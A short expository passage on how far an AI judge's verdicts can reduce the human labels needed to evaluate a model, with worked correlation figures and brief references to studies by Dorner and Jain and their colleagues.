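Even unlimited free verdicts can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge marks 90% of its answers correctly. If all the judge's mistakes are rejections of right answers, ρ² is 0.44, so 1,000 labels become about 560. If half its mistakes are rejections of right answers and half are acceptances of wrong ones, ρ² is only 0.20. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the reduction was even smaller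 than this limit.

A lenient judge saves even fewer labels. One that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback, as in the example above, would save only about 6%. Jain and colleagues need no labels for a new model, but they have to assume that their judges make mistakes on it at the same rates as on the old ones.
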